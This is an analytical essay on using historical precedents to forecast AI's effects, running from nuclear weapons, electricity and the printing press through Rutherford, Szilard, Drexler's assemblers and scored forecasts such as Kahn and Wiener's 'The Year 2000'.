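Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tested a simpler version of the method on two government programmes in a European country, one subsidising laptops for students and the other training parents in internet safety. Fifty-five experts answered five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop. Twenty used unaided judgement and twenty used analogies. Ten took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers, and five met to share analogies and agree on a forecast.

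The average error, as a percentage of the true figure, was 95% for unaided judgement and 87% for analogies, an improvement of 8.4%. The Delphi group's error was 69% and the dinner group's was 43%. The small gain from analogies depends on one question, about how many weeks the laptop scheme would take to reach half the students. On the other four questions, the analogy group's average error was 72%, against 65% for the unaided group.

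This was not a close replication, because the experts made the final forecasts themselves, whereas Green and Armstrong had used a rule for that step. The experts also recalled only about one analogy each, too few for the method to work well if the earlier results are right. The dinner group's success conflicts with the earlier finding that collaboration didn't help, but it comes from a single group of five people with high expertise.

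A procedure also cannot protect a forecast from a biased description of the problem. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to climate change, describing the target situation as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), called the approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the situation as an alarm encourages people to look for other alarms rather than other physical processes that scientists have measured. Similarly, asking for precedents for "AI hype" will produce a different list from asking for precedents for "automating research".

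None of these tests concerned a transformative technology, so their accuracy figures do not carry over to forecasts about AI. Forecasters can still adopt the habit of writing down several cases, with the differences as well as the similarities. Direct experience seemed to help in the conflicts, but nobody alive today experienced older precedents such as the Industrial Revolution or the spread of the printing press.

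### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The similarities they usually cite are that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could cause harm on a global scale. These similarities may justify concern, but they do not show that a particular nuclear policy would work for AI, so each lesson needs separate support.

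Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because even wartime security would leave rivals close behind. The analogy holds up fairly well, because a trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief could take the finished product as well as the design.

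Another analogy comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some researchers explain this as a refusal to lock in American dominance. If they are right, rivals would probably also reject an AI agreement that preserved the leader's advantage. That reasoning depends on how competing states bargain rather than on nuclear physics. However, the early Cold War, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also contributed to the plan's failure, and one case is not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

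The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest for inspection and control. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They say AI has no equivalent bottleneck because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leaders within months. Supporters of controls answer that training advanced AI requires specialised chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Controlling chips could slow the training of new models, but it does much less once someone has released a trained model that others can copy. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material.

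Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that it provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, shows which policies might fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. These are fair reasons to read nuclear history, but a useful vocabulary does not make any forecast more probable. When researchers conclude that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, most of the evidence comes from what they know about AI.

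### The printing press

Writers who compare AI to the printing press may mean that AI will spread information more widely, weaken existing authorities or speed up cultural change. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose separating such claims by asking which human activity the technology affects, what principle it uses to organise knowledge, and what mechanism puts that principle into practice.

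They also distinguish structural effects, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent effects, which depend on people's choices and on institutions. One structural effect of the printing press was that it became possible to print thousands of identical copies, without the errors scribes made when copying by hand. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into local languages and princes who protected the reformers. Someone who predicts a comparable upheaval from AI therefore has to identify the choices and institutions it would depend on.

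The structural effect does not carry over well either. A press reproduces a fixed text that readers can trace to an author or printer. A large language model composes a new answer from statistical patterns, may word it differently each time, and usually does not show where each part came from. Qadri and colleagues consider this loss of sources structural, and think that adding citations afterwards only partly repairs it. They acknowledge that the boundary is open to dispute, since developers could publish their training data or invest more in understanding how models work. Their framework gives no dates or probabilities, so it can help identify a poor comparison but cannot produce a forecast.

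### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

In a 2017 talk, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity". Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy. People who use this analogy expect AI to have large effects, but often only after a long wait.

The usual example is factory electrification. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how early electrified factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the newsletter's thesis, Narayanan uses this history as a precedent for slow organisational change and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

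The same cause could plausibly delay AI, since a hospital or bank must also reorganise its work, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. The delay could be shorter because a new AI model can reach existing computers the day its developer releases it, while electricity needed power stations, wiring and often new buildings. AI may also be able to do some of the planning and retraining, which electric motors could not. Legal limits and disagreements among the people involved would remain, so electricity is better evidence that delays will occur than of how long they will last.

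### The Industrial Revolution

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI's effect on mental work with the effect of machines on manufacturing. Machines made production cheaper and much larger, eliminated some occupations and created others. Makrehchi expects AI to bring long-run growth too, after a turbulent period in which institutions largely determine who benefits.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, raises a problem with this comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to jobs that needed their brains. If machines also take over mental work, it is unclear what jobs people would move to. The analogy therefore supports a forecast of new jobs only if some valuable work remains that AI cannot do as cheaply, or that customers want a human to do. Evidence from the 19th century cannot show whether such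 work will remain.

Anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI has also chosen the case because of its outcome, so it should be given less weight as evidence, to the same degree as the Stradivarius violins.

Makrehchi looks at several cases, including writing, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed all of them into new institutions. This is better than relying on one precedent, but the result depends on what counts as "absorbed". The cases include the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, which killed a large part of the population of the Americas. Someone scoring that case from the point of view of the people who lived there would be unlikely to call it a successful adjustment. The structured procedure has the same problem when experts match a past outcome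 to an option on the list.

### Which part of the past to extrapolate

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about history than about engineering. Their best example is a long dispute between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil thinks technology is growing exponentially, while Modis thinks it is in the steep middle part of an S-curve, which flattens as growth approaches a limit. The two curves look much alike until the S-curve starts to flatten, so the same data can support either view.

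Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he did not present this as a rigorous prediction. US use is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that the underlying questions are not open to scientific proof. That seems too strong, since both beliefs about history led to checkable predictions.

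The argument for relying on past cases is strongest where the reference class is obvious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. When he asked a colleague to recall similar projects, the colleague said that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The teams and their tasks were similar, but it is much harder to argue that AI is similar to any earlier technology.

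### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson used past growth to forecast the effects of AI. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into three periods: hunting, when the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years; farming, when it doubled every 900 years; and industry, when it doubled every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought that machines able to do almost all human work were the most likely cause.

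That extraordinary forecast shows that arguing from precedent does not always lead to cautious predictions. Its weakness is that it rests on only two transitions and on rough estimates of ancient growth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that precedents are reliable when the same causes produce the old and new cases, and that AI would not meet this condition. Farming and industry changed how people lived and worked, but the human brains producing new ideas stayed much the same. An AI system that could redesign itself would improve the source of the ideas, and each improvement could make the next one easier. In that case a single project might overtake the rest of the world, which Hanson considered unlikely.

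Hanson replied that a causal theory also needs a track record. Economists have tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many cases, while nobody had tested a theory of self-improving machines. He also argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and trade, so no firm stays far ahead for long. Yudkowsky used a precedent of his own, which was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. This suggests that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects, but evolution took millions of years to make those changes, and engineers may face different obstacles.

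Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must assume that exponential progress will continue. This criticism applies more to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky, whose argument does not depend on a long-run exponential trend. Yudkowsky does need to show that the returns from self-improvement would not quickly diminish.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies

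Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from history, but their precedents are technologies that spread slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a long chain of causes between a gain in AI's abilities and its effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Before deployment has much effect, companies must make products, change how they work and comply with regulations. The guide argues that this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on their power lie outside the systems.

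In its favour, this view attributes delay to a cause that economists have observed before, and it does not depend on AI being weak. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument, pointing to average economic growth and an American unemployment rate below 5%. They do not extend the argument to criminal misuse, because a criminal can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

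The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, believes that AI research is another exception. AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they work, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. If those systems can do most of the research needed to build better ones, AI could advance very quickly while the rest of the economy still looks normal. A slow start would then be weak evidence about what comes next. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

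Whether research would speed up in this way depends on what limits it. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years as ideas become harder to find. This favours the sceptics if the supply of researchers grows slowly. Progress continued in the past because societies put more people and money into research, and AI might provide the equivalent of many more researchers. The AI systems would still need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could cancel much of the gain.

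Some of the disagreement is about the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as accepting that AI may be able to replace people in much of their work within a few decades, which many readers would not call normal.

Each view would gain support from different observations:

| View | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Hanson | Growth accelerates across the whole economy, with many firms and countries keeping pace |
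| Yudkowsky | One AI project rapidly pulls far ahead, mainly by improving its own design |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI's abilities keep improving, but years still pass before each advance changes how most organisations work |
| AI Futures Project | AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research, even after allowing for increases in computing power |

Ordinary economic statistics cannot yet do much to settle the dispute between the last two. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement by people from both sides, describes AI as a mostly normal technology until developers build a strong form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If both sides expect normal growth and employment before then, observing them has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely favors either view. The statement also predicts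 that AI will reach the top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If this shared prediction fails, that would count against both sides, but neither outcome would show which side is right.

Evidence from inside AI development is more useful. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. They criticised Google for describing the instructions as a single prompt when they ran to thousands of lines, and for not releasing the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The AI Futures Project's argument requires that ability, but it also requires agents to choose and interpret experiments well enough to speed up AI research, which building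 a familiar kind of software does not test.

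## Nuclear energy and molecular nanotechnology as opposite precedents

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that people who expected power from the atom were "talking moonshine", but a nuclear reactor was running nine years later. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things atom by atom, but forty years later nobody has made one. People cite Rutherford when they think experts are dismissing a bold claim too quickly, and Drexler when they think enthusiasts are overselling one.

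### What Rutherford said

Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, made the remark on 11 September 1933 at a scientific meeting in Leicester. Newspapers and journals printed versions that differ on whether he ruled out atomic power altogether or only one way of producing it.

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version of Rutherford's moonshine warning that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the Times report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford called bombarding atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". A popular version on the website Today in Science History has him calling the energy itself "a very poor kind of thing", which turns a criticism of one method into a criticism of the energy source. New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian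 printed a news-agency telegram, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), that had no qualifications. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes the warning but also describes the neutron, which one of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered the year before, as "a very powerful weapon of research".

Rutherford had good evidence against the proton method as a source of power, and nobody has ever made a power source this way. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got back.

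Rutherford did not think the question was closed. Around 1930 he told a British official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon, while Badash and colleagues think he was probably irritated by wild speculation. If Jenkin is right, the remark is not an example of an expert's mistaken belief.

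Rutherford's weakest argument, which he gave to a friend, was that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet. The physicist Otto Frisch reasoned similarly in 1939 from the survival of uranium deposits. Scientists later discovered that a deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

Other experts at the time disagreed with one another. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr doubted in the mid-1930s that anyone would harness nuclear energy. Lev Landau said in 1934 that it would be possible if someone found a neutron-triggered reaction that releases more neutrons.

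Several other famous bad predictions have weaker sources than Rutherford's. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saying that there was a world market for about five computers, or of Charles Duell, the head of the US patent office, saying in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. People misuse optimistic predictions too. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, did speak in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter", but he was describing what his listeners' children might enjoy, along with safe high-speed travel and much longer lives. People now repeat the phrase as a promise about the first nuclear power stations.

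### What Szilard knew

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about Rutherford's talk in The Times. According to the usual story, he was waiting at a traffic light on 12 September when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would produce four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Neutrons could sustain such a reaction better than protons because they have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

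In the more complicated account by Badash and colleagues, Szilard first went to the Cavendish Laboratory and proposed a chain of reactions that used charged particles. Rutherford knew that it was hopelessly inefficient, and Szilard later said he was thrown out of Rutherford's office. Szilard seems to have turned to neutrons only after that visit.

Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. He applied for a patent in 1934 and hoped to use beryllium, then indium, but neither works. In late December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, to withdraw it. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, a process that physicists soon named fission. When Szilard heard about this, he cabled London to cancel his request. By April 1939 experiments in Paris and New York had shown that each fission releases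 between two and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. According to *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987), fission came five years after the idea, the first reactor nine years and the atomic bomb twelve.

Szilard has become a precedent in the debate about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction and then put the chance at 10%. The page treats this as an example of an expert's poor intuition about drastic change. But the exchange took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when it was still unknown whether uranium would release enough neutrons. The fact that a chain reaction proved possible is also weak evidence that a 10% forecast was bad judgement. The page is partly right that someone can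 recognise a revolutionary technology before it exists. Szilard recognised what a chain reaction would require, but he could not know whether it was physically possible.

### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would follow a program to hold reactive molecules in the right position and make them bond, one after another. As evidence that such machines could exist, Drexler pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells by joining smaller molecules in the order that genetic instructions specify. He thought engineers could make tougher machines that worked with many more materials.

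The plan relied on assemblers that could copy themselves. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to assemble it. If that one machine became two after an hour and the number kept doubling every hour, there would be about 10¹⁵ machines after 50 hours, and together they could assemble the gram in less than a minute. Self-copying explains both the hopes for extremely cheap manufacturing and the fears of machines that multiply out of control.

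In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the technology, reported that Drexler had in 1995 given 2015 as a rough date. Yudkowsky himself guessed 2010 at the latest. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, later drew up a four-stage plan. The group expected to finish the first three stages, up to assembling many structures in parallel, by 2023, and to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

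The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that there is no room for enough mechanical "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom bonded to one might not come off where the builder wanted it.

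In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that ribosomes and enzymes have none, and that an assembler would likewise bring whole reactive molecules together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that machines limited to water-based chemistry could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water and would control reactions by positioning the molecules.

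Smalley's argument was strong against a universal machine that could build any arrangement of atoms, but weaker against one with a limited set of reactions. Drexler had calculations but no working example. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile molecular manufacturing would be.

### What laboratories have achieved

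Drexler proposed making chemical bonds by mechanical positioning, a method called mechanosynthesis. Researchers had already used mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms in 2003, but Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with carbon on diamond. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began experiments for them in 2008. After ten months on diamond he had only a few poor images of the surface, so he switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare. In 2023 he said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe microscope, the type of instrument used in these experiments.

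CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has since gone further, and Freitas and Merkle have co-written some of its papers. The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally passes a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which tall molecules standing on a surface act as the sharp tips and the structure is built on a flat silicon chip above them. The first demonstration removed single hydrogen atoms.

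*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) reports using the method to add carbon. Each tool molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, strip off the iodine, switch off the voltage and move the chip towards the tool until the carbon bonds to the silicon. They then pull back. The team calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon are almost equally strong, which is the situation Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection describes. Yet the carbon ended up where the team wanted it in 93% of attempts. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) reports removing silicon atoms as well.

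| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The team's largest carbon pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. Errors would soon limit larger patterns. If attempts are independent, the first four operations in the table would all succeed about 70% of the time, but 100 operations at 93% would all succeed only about once in 1,000 tries. Blue and colleagues report a first form of error correction by picking up stray silicon atoms. The carbon work also took place at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), and each tool molecule delivers only one pair.

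Automation is improving separately. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb, using about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. It slid the molecules across a copper surface but did not bond them into a solid object, and a person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip.

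By late 2026, researchers had placed carbon atoms by mechanosynthesis, though on silicon rather than diamond. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) fairly describes this as only a step towards molecular assemblers. Nobody has built an assembler, or any machine that copies itself by mechanosynthesis.

### Would more money have made the difference?

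Drexler's defenders say that assemblers are late because hardly anyone paid for the work. Drexler argued in *Radical Abundance* (2013) that governments had spent heavily on research they called nanotechnology, but most of the money went to new materials and other conventional chemistry. On this view, the dates were missed because of what funders chose to support, so they are weak evidence about whether assemblers can be built.

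The recent results give this reply some support, because a large, funded team made progress that scattered efforts had not. Cowie and colleagues received money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, and their paper has more than 40 authors. But Moriarty's trouble with diamond was technical, and instruments improved in the meantime, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from that of better tools. The reply also doesn't excuse the missed dates, because a forecaster who names a year is also predicting that someone will fund the work, unless she says otherwise.

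Funding complicates the nuclear precedent as well. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project because it was at war and feared a German bomb. Someone who uses those twelve years to estimate how quickly a new technology will arrive is assuming similar urgency.

### Why neither precedent settles a new claim

Szilard's case in 1937 looked much like Drexler's in 2003. Each man's idea broke no known law of physics, but he had no working device and faced an eminent critic. The outcomes differed partly because uranium releases neutrons when it fissions, which nobody knew in 1937. Once physicists had measured those neutrons, they could see a fairly direct route to a reactor. Mechanosynthesis has had no equivalent discovery, and each success so far has left many further engineering problems.

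It therefore helps to ask whether a new technology depends on one missing fact or on a long series of improvements. A missing fact may be discovered suddenly or never. Improvements are easier to track, but forecasters can badly underestimate how many are needed. It may not be clear in advance which kind of technology it is, and two cases chosen because their outcomes differed cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

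### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined how often technologies had advanced in sudden jumps, as evidence about whether AI might do so.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the energy released by a kilogram of explosive. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record length of a ship had been growing by one metre a year and a new ship beat the record by 120 metres, the jump would be worth about 120 years. The paper reports ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century and another 53 that were smaller or less certain, including five clear jumps worth between ten and 100 years.

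The first nuclear weapons are among the ten because they released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. They were not clearly a jump in energy per dollar, so the result depends on the measure. A large jump also need not transform society. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is among the ten but failed commercially.

The main bias in the sample is that AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that its researchers thought might contain large jumps. It found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of them, and because of the bias it describes this result as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a different list of 50 technologies and classifies 12 of them (24%) as having made a big jump. It assumes that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test,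 which would lower the rate to 8%.

These figures are better evidence than a single anecdote, but they address a narrower question than the one Rutherford and Drexler raise. AI Impacts needed a record of progress to measure, and technologies that never arrived have none, so assemblers could not have appeared in the study as a failure. To estimate how often proposed technologies succeed, researchers would need a list of proposals compiled before the outcomes were known.

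### One path or many

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that sceptics often imagine one way to build a technology, find a step that looks too hard and conclude that the technology will fail. This is a general reason to distrust them, because a technology needs only one successful path. Critics of early aviation, for example, could correctly say that nobody would copy a bird's wing and still be wrong about flight.

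Suppose a path has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so all five succeed about 3% of the time. With ten such paths, independent of one another, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. If all ten also depend on the same extra step, which has a 20% chance of success, the total falls to about 5%. Gwern accepts this limit and allows sceptical arguments that rest on a law of physics or an unavoidable bottleneck.

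The physicist Robert Millikan made the mistake that Gwern describes. In the late 1920s he argued that people could never do great damage with atomic energy, because only the heaviest elements, which make up less than 1% of matter, would release energy by breaking up. Badash and colleagues point out that he overlooked fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy, and that 1% of the Earth's crust is still an enormous amount of material. Smalley's objection about fingers has the same weakness.

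Szilard's search fits the argument less well. He could test many elements, but every path to a chain reaction needed an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed. The Manhattan Project, one of Gwern's main examples, pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once, but only after the discovery of fission had removed that bottleneck. The number of paths a sceptic could list in 1937 would have been a poor guide to the chance of success.

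Nanotechnology shows that having several paths to a technology does not ensure that it arrives quickly. Researchers could work with proteins, DNA or microscope tips, and when diamond proved too difficult they moved to silicon. Those alternatives are a good reason not to say that an assembler will never be built, but none had produced one by 2015. Fusion power has been late for decades even though researchers have pursued several reactor designs in parallel. Different paths can share difficulties, and they draw on the same money and people. Gwern's examples are mostly successes, so they do not show how often a technology with many possible paths still fails to arrive.

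## "The Year 2000" and other collections of scored technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They chose the items before anyone could know the outcomes, so the list avoids the main weakness of hand-picked cases like Rutherford's and Drexler's. Researchers have since scored this list and several other collections of old forecasts. The hit rates (the share of forecasts that came true) range from 14% to more than 80%, partly because the researchers used very different rules for what counts as true.

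### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn was already known as a nuclear strategist when he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. *The Year 2000*, his book with Wiener, brought together five years of the institute's work on the future.

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate the 100 items independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, 2 a good prediction that had materialised, 3 "not yet", 4 simply wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" An item counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule was fairly strict, since an item failed if six judges gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3, even though most of the panel thought it had happened.

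About 45% of the items were judged correct. Albright sorted them into nine fields. About 80% of the items on computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, civilian uses of nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

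Albright thought that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends today. The economist John Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Albright's advice therefore works only if forecasters can tell which trends will last.

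### How wording and judges change the score

Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) notes that Albright's judges agreed most about items with one obvious meaning, such as "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers". They agreed least about items like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Aerobics classes and home exercise machines might fulfill that forecast, or Kahn and Wiener might have meant a more technical invention.

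Kahn and Wiener's laser item predicted "multiple applications" and listed eight possibilities, from measuring and welding to power transmission and weapons. Two successful uses would have made it literally correct, so its high rating is weak evidence that they knew which uses would succeed.

The item on nuclear explosives has the opposite problem. It predicted their use for excavation and mining, among other things. A literal reader could call at least part of this true, because the Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, some of them to move earth. The judges presumably took the prediction to mean a routine, accepted practice, which never developed.

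The futurist Andy Hines later judged the same 100 items, trying to be strict, and decided that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. His strict figure is near Albright's, which suggests that the result does not depend on one unusual panel. But half credit for the close calls would have raised his score to just over 60%.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Muehlhauser considered Albright's method reasonable, so he did not judge the items again. He asked how many of them Kahn and Wiener had expected to come true.

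Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each item. They wrote that for every innovation on the list, some responsible person would argue that it was very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser interprets this as odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more than 83% likely, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of them to happen, but only about 45 did.

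This would be severe overconfidence. In older experiments that Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were usually right 70 to 80% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every item a 50% chance.

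Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient interpretation, in which "a great likelihood" meant anything from 65% to 90%. Even at 65% for every item, the Brier score would have been about 0.29. Kahn and Wiener called the 100 innovations "very likely", so a hit rate below half counts against their judgement, even though the book says it is not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Forecasts with separate dates

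All 100 items on Kahn and Wiener's list had the same deadline. When forecasters give each event its own date, scorers can also check the timing. In 2011 the Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became Bryce, began a project of this kind for the US Department of Defense.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the first stage, which covered about 300 technology forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the second stage, led by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by government agencies, companies, academics and others, and managed to check 1,055 of the forecasts.

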